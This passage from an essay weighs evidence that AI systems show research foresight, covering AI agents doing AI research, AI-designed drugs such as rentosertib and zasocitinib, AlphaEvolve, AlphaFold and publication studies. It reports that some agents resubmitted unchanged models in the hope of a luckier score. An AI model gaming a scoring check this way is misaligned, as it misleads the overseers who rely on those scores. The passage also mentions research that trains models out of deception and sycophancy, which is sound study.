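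The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected this work to end in errors that the agents couldn't fix. But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to those the human researchers had started with, but the agents tested them poorly. They used small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and quickly gave up on ideas that didn't work on those. The agent working on changed data dropped six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining days writing a paper to argue that no approach of that kind could work. Small tests can easily lead a researcher to reject approaches that do work. If six approaches all work, but each test has a one-in-five chance of detecting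 it, a researcher who trusts the tests will discard about five of the six.

The agents' automated reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Over 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. To test whether the software around the model caused these problems, the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. That agent spent its budget in just over two days but otherwise made many of the same mistakes.

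Two projects are a small sample, and a fairer comparison would include papers by human researchers who had the same six days. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own answers to the same questions, which they had spent months on. Some of the team, including Narayanan and Kapoor, are well known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which the paper discusses as a possible source of bias. Still, bias does not easily explain the reviewers' specific criticisms of the data and reasoning, many of which the automated reviewers also raised.

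An experiment from the following month seems to show the opposite. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents to correct unwanted behaviour in language models, such as deception or agreeing with whatever a user believes. For each of ten kinds of behaviour, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, and received a score. The agents could see one another's results.

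For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour the method had closed:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}.$$

The researchers then combined the results from three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

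For comparison, 28 human researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. The improvements on the benchmarks that the agents had been optimising carried over to a benchmark they never saw, to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and to larger models.

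Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods for each behaviour, compared with about four human ideas. If the agents and the researchers were equally good, and the quality of their ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of four about 1.0. The larger number of attempts could therefore produce a large lead even if the agents had no advantage in foresight. Luck also raised some of those scores, and 26 of the 1,601 methods from all the runs were unchanged models that an agent had resubmitted in the hope of a better score.

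If the runs lasted the full 48 hours at a steady pace, the 6.4 hours the agents took would be enough to try about 20 methods. The agents therefore typically needed a series of scored attempts to beat the best idea from people who had only one attempt. This is a strong result for automated trial and error, but the agents' first guesses were not clearly superhuman.

A second experiment suggests that the agents were reasonably good at choosing a direction. The researchers began 30 new runs with a human idea and 30 without one, and the human ideas made no difference to the results. At least on problems with a score, the agents didn't need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start. Two of the three researchers named on the paper work at Anthropic, whose model they were testing, but they have published their code and benchmarks for others to check.

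### Does the numerical target explain the difference?

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8 to do AI research, so the choice of model doesn't explain why one result was so much better than the other. The obvious difference is that Chen and colleagues' agents had a numerical target. When a method failed, the score fell, and the next agent could build on a better method. Kirgis and colleagues' agents received only verdicts and criticism from automated reviewers. From these they could tell that the paper was poor, but not whether a new direction was better. In a single test run, Chen and colleagues' agents did worse when they couldn't read one another's results, which is weak evidence that feedback on earlier attempts matters.

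But the two experiments differed in other ways, either of which could explain part of the gap. The first required a method that beat a few untested ideas, while the second required a paper good enough for a leading conference. Attempts took half an hour in the first, but a serious test of a hypothesis in the second could take much longer.

The target also reflected a good deal of human judgement. Chen and colleagues chose the behaviours, checked that the benchmarks measured them, and combined the scores so that a method couldn't succeed on one benchmark by failing on another. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves which data would make a convincing test, and both human reviewers called their choice a major flaw. Detecting changed data could have been a scored task if someone had supplied realistic datasets and counted how many changes each method caught. Running the same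 project with and without such a score would show how much of the failure was due to its absence. If the agents succeeded with the score, that would suggest their main weakness is deciding what to measure.

A target also helps less when each attempt is slow. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow down on problems that appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, because agents won't be able to try hundreds of methods. They propose training a system, as Wen and colleagues did, to predict which methods will work before anyone runs them. They expect automated research to need such predictions where trial and error becomes impractical, though it can often do without them now.

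## Outcomes in use: drug trials, deployed algorithms and research output

Controlled comparisons use prepared tasks, whereas in practical use a drug has to help patients and an algorithm has to handle whatever work arrives. Results from practical use can show that an AI-assisted choice was valuable, but they rarely show whether the foresight came from the system or its users, because people usually share in the choice and nobody records what they would have chosen without the system.

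### Why a clinical trial is a slow verifier

A company starts testing a drug because it predicts, for instance, that blocking a certain protein will do people with a certain disease more good than harm. Software can often predict whether a molecule will attach to the protein, but whether the protein matters enough to the disease depends on the whole body. The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt said at a Shanghai conference that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients (City News Service, *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*, 2026).

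Companies therefore have to test the prediction on people, in three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with an alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) cites estimates from the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that about 70 per cent of drugs move on from phase 1, 33 per cent from phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent from phase 3.

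Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion (Bilodeau, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, 2026). A system like AlphaEvolve can learn from thousands of scores in a single run, while a drug company may wait years for one result.

That result is also noisy, because patients get better or worse for reasons unrelated to the drug. Suppose a trial compares two groups of $n$ patients, and individual changes in health have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between the groups' averages then has a margin of error of about

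$$\pm 1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

Halving the margin takes four times as many patients.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the drug that best tests AI's ability to predict. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how Insilico used a predictive AI system to pick the protein TNIK as a target, then used generative AI to design a molecule to block it. Going from finding the target to choosing a candidate for further testing took about 18 months. According to AIAIAI.FYI, one of the lead investigators in the drug's trial says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

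After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico tested the drug on 71 patients at 22 sites in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that this phase 2a trial mainly tested safety. The trial randomly assigned patients to four groups of nearly equal size, which took a placebo, 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day for 12 weeks. Patients could continue their usual medicines. Neither they nor their doctors knew who was taking the placebo.

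Doctors follow the disease through forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. BiopharmaTrend's *AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor Shows Lung Function Gains in IPF* (2025) reports that forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* notes that blood markers of scarring fell. Side effects included liver problems and diarrhoea.

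The difference of about 119 millilitres is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 200 millilitres, the margin of error would be about 131 millilitres, so the true difference could be zero. The 60 mg group was also one of three that took the drug, which made it more likely that at least one would show a good result by chance. Twelve weeks is also a short time for a disease that progresses over years.

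Insilico's co-chief executive, Feng Ren, co-wrote *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* quotes the researchers' own conclusion that the drug needs longer trials with more patients from around the world.

A phase 3 trial began in September 2026. City News Service reports that it will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks and run until the end of 2029. If it has two equal groups and the same spread between patients, its margin of error would be about 44 millilitres. A clear success would be strong evidence that the software had identified a useful target specialists had overlooked. It would not show how many of the software's other suggestions Insilico's scientists had rejected, or how good those were.

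### Zasocitinib and the AI label

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, as pharmaphorum reports in *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The biotechnology company Nimbus discovered the drug, and the Japanese drugmaker Takeda bought it for $4 billion.

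Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. In two phase 3 trials, 33.4 and 25.2 per cent of patients taking it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 1 per cent on a placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). Takeda also ran a more demanding comparison with deucravacitinib, a Bristol Myers Squibb drug that blocks the same protein. Skin cleared completely in 36.5 per cent of the 301 patients who took zasocitinib and 13.9 per cent of the 303 who took deucravacitinib, according to Takeda's *Zasocitinib Delivered Superior Efficacy Versus Deucravacitinib in New Phase 3 Head-to-Head Results* (2026).

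So zasocitinib is very likely the better of the two drugs. But TYK2 was already a known target, so software contributed at most to designing the molecule. A third company, Alumis, reported complete clearance in more than 40 per cent of patients with its own TYK2 drug, though that was after 24 weeks.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning and physics-based simulations, and drug companies used such simulations long before the current wave of AI. BioSpace ran the headline *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, but Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for a compound that the company identified in 2020. His reluctance is more credible because the label could have brought his company publicity.

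There is no agreed threshold for calling a drug AI-designed. AI already has a clear phase 3 success if zasocitinib counts; otherwise, the first would have to come from drugs such as rentosertib and GB-0895, an asthma antibody from Generate Biomedicines. Generate says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body. Two phase 3 trials of GB-0895, each planned for 786 people, should produce results in late 2028 or early 2029.

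Other candidates have failed. Bilodeau reports that Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles, but the drug never got beyond an early trial. AIAIAI.FYI mentions two other drugs, one that its developers dropped in phase 1 and one that failed in phase 2a.

### Success rates by phase

Success rates across many drugs give a fairer picture than individual drugs because they include failures. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, an analysis of drugs from companies built around AI. According to City News Service, they found that 80 to 90 per cent succeeded in phase 1, well above the industry average, but about 40 per cent succeeded in phase 2, which they considered comparable to other drugs.

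Success in phase 1 depends heavily on properties that chemists can measure beforehand, such as how a molecule dissolves and which unintended proteins it binds. Phase 2 is the first serious test of whether blocking the target helps patients. An advantage that appears in phase 1 and disappears in phase 2 would fit the view that AI improves most at what people can check quickly. However, the sample was small, and four successes in ten trials, for example, would be compatible with a true rate from 12 to 74 per cent.

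The conclusion also depends on the comparison group. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* puts the AI companies' rate of advancing from phase 2 at 45 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the whole industry. That looks like a real advantage, although the 45 per cent rate is close to the one Jayatunga and colleagues found unremarkable.

Even a large and reliable difference in success rates might come from companies choosing easier diseases and targets rather than from better predictions. Suppose drugs for well-understood targets succeed in phase 2 45 per cent of the time and drugs for new targets 25 per cent of the time, whoever designs them. If 80 per cent of AI companies' drugs have well-understood targets, their overall rate will be 41 per cent. Other companies that split their drugs equally between the two kinds of target will have a rate of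 35 per cent, even though they are just as good at designing drugs.

A company also decides whether its drug advances to the next trial phase. A small firm with only one promising product may continue after a weak result that would make a large company stop, and a firm that runs out of money may abandon a good drug. Companies also have more reason to advertise AI's role in a success than in a failure, which further biases which drugs get the AI label.

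Even Ren, who sells AI-developed drugs, says they have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have completed late-stage trials. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, a review of the previous year, likewise concludes that AI speeds up early research but has not solved clinical failure. He points out that in several partnerships announced at more than $5 billion, the drug company paid only 2 per cent of that sum upfront. The rest depends on results, so the headline figures are weak evidence of the buyers' confidence.

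### Forecasting trials in advance

Forecasts of individual trials test foresight more directly. BioinvestGPT, a company in Copenhagen, simulates how virtual patients would respond to a drug. In July 2026, it gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials, and by early October it had been right about five of six, according to *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

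BioinvestGPT went against expert opinion when it correctly predicted that del-desiran, a drug for a rare muscle disease, would have an insignificant benefit. Novartis's chief executive had predicted annual sales of up to $5 billion for the drug. Novartis shares fell by 11 per cent when the trial missed its goal, so investors had evidently expected better. BioinvestGPT's one mistake was to predict success for pelacarsen, a heart drug that failed.

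Because Reuters had the forecasts beforehand, the company could not leave out its errors. But predicting a disappointing result every time would have been correct in four of the six cases, and coin flips would match or beat BioinvestGPT's score about one time in nine. The Reuters story doesn't compare the forecasts with those of specialists in each disease, and other companies with similar tools may have made worse forecasts that they didn't share with a journalist in advance. Comparing fifty such forecasts with those of experienced trial designers would be much more informative than another AI-designed drug in phase 1.

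### AlphaEvolve at Google

Google could check AlphaEvolve's practical algorithms far more quickly. One of them helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while it still has idle processors, which then go to waste. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for matching jobs to machines to reduce this waste. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2025 that the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

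Data centres are unusually well suited to such a search. Google logs which jobs arrived and what each one needed, so a simulator can replay them under a new rule and measure the wasted resources. Trying a bad rule uses only simulation time. The researchers tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measurements after Google deployed it confirmed the simulator's results. Engineers can also read the rule and remove it if it causes trouble.

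The rule worked on new jobs as predicted, but it relies on next month's jobs resembling last month's, and nobody was trying to defeat it. Drug developers have no patient simulator they can trust as much.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that runs constantly, for multiplying matrices when Google trains its Gemini models. The kernel became 23 per cent faster, and total training time fell by 1 per cent. These figures fit together if the kernel took up a share $k$ of training time, because the total saving is then

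$$k\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.19\,k,$$

which is 1 per cent when $k$ is a little over 5 per cent. Speeding up one step has a limited effect when the other steps take as long as before.

AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google added the change to the design of a forthcoming AI chip after verifying that the circuit still worked correctly. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of FlashAttention, a widely used program for running language models, by 32.5 per cent in the best case, though typical gains may be smaller.

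Google took all these measurements itself, and outsiders can't repeat the ones inside its data centres. The company had an interest in impressive figures, but also a financial reason to get them right, since it uses the algorithms. The algorithms replaced work that skilled engineers had already optimised, so they are good evidence of superhuman results on well-specified subproblems, though people chose those subproblems and wrote the evaluators.

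Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so the system helped to speed up the training of its own successors. This is the kind of testable improvement that concerns Yudkowsky, but so far it is small. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive reductions of 1 per cent.

### AlphaFold in the laboratory

AlphaFold is used far beyond DeepMind, the company that built it, because DeepMind has released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. These predictions help with X-ray crystallography, the main method of measuring a protein's structure. To calculate where the atoms are, researchers need the strength of each reflected X-ray beam and its phase, which describes how the peaks of its waves line up with those of other beams. Detectors record only the strength. A predicted structure gives researchers approximate phases, which they can then improve using the measurements.

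Terwilliger and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, tested an automatic procedure that uses AlphaFold predictions to determine protein structures from X-ray data. They ran it on data for 215 recently published structures. In 87 per cent of cases, it placed at least half of the protein's amino acids within 2 Å of their published positions. Even a partly wrong prediction was useful, because the procedure could correct it using the X-ray data.

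AlphaFold 2's predictions seem to have led scientists to measure more protein structures, although they could have made measurements less valuable. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found in 2025 that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. Laboratories that adopted it may already have been more ambitious or better funded, so AlphaFold may not have caused the whole increase. Blind contests have firmly established that AlphaFold can predict protein shapes, and these studies show that its predictions are useful. Biologists decided which proteins were worth studying, so the studies are not evidence that AlphaFold can predict which biological questions matter.

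### Publication records

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied AI's effect on research as a whole. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

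Collectively, though, papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than other papers, and the scientists who wrote follow-up work engaged with one another 22 per cent less. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards established areas with plenty of data, which matches Hassabis's view of which problems suit AI. These findings are a reason not to treat a rise in output as evidence that AI helps people find better questions.

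The individual gains are hard to interpret. Productive scientists may adopt new methods sooner, and a fashionable method can attract citations whether or not its predictions are good. Because the study covers several decades, much of the AI in it is ordinary machine learning for analysing data. It therefore provides little evidence about agents that propose their own hypotheses.

### The disavowed study of a materials firm

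For a few months, economists seemed to have much better evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), by a doctoral student at MIT, reported that a large American company had given 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for designing materials. According to the paper, the company introduced the tool to different teams at randomly chosen times, which would have provided a comparison group. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more new product prototypes.

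Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, economists at MIT, had praised the paper. After a computer scientist questioned it in early 2025, they took their concerns to the university. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for it to be withdrawn from public circulation. MIT did not explain what was wrong, citing student privacy laws. None of the paper's figures can be used as evidence for or against AI.

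The loss matters because the study appeared to show how much of the foresight came from the tool and how much from its users, which other records of practical use do not show. It claimed that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, because the best could tell which of the tool's suggestions were worth testing. If that had been true, much of the foresight would have come from the users. To find out, a real company would have to introduce such a tool at random, record every suggestion, and test some of those its scientists reject.
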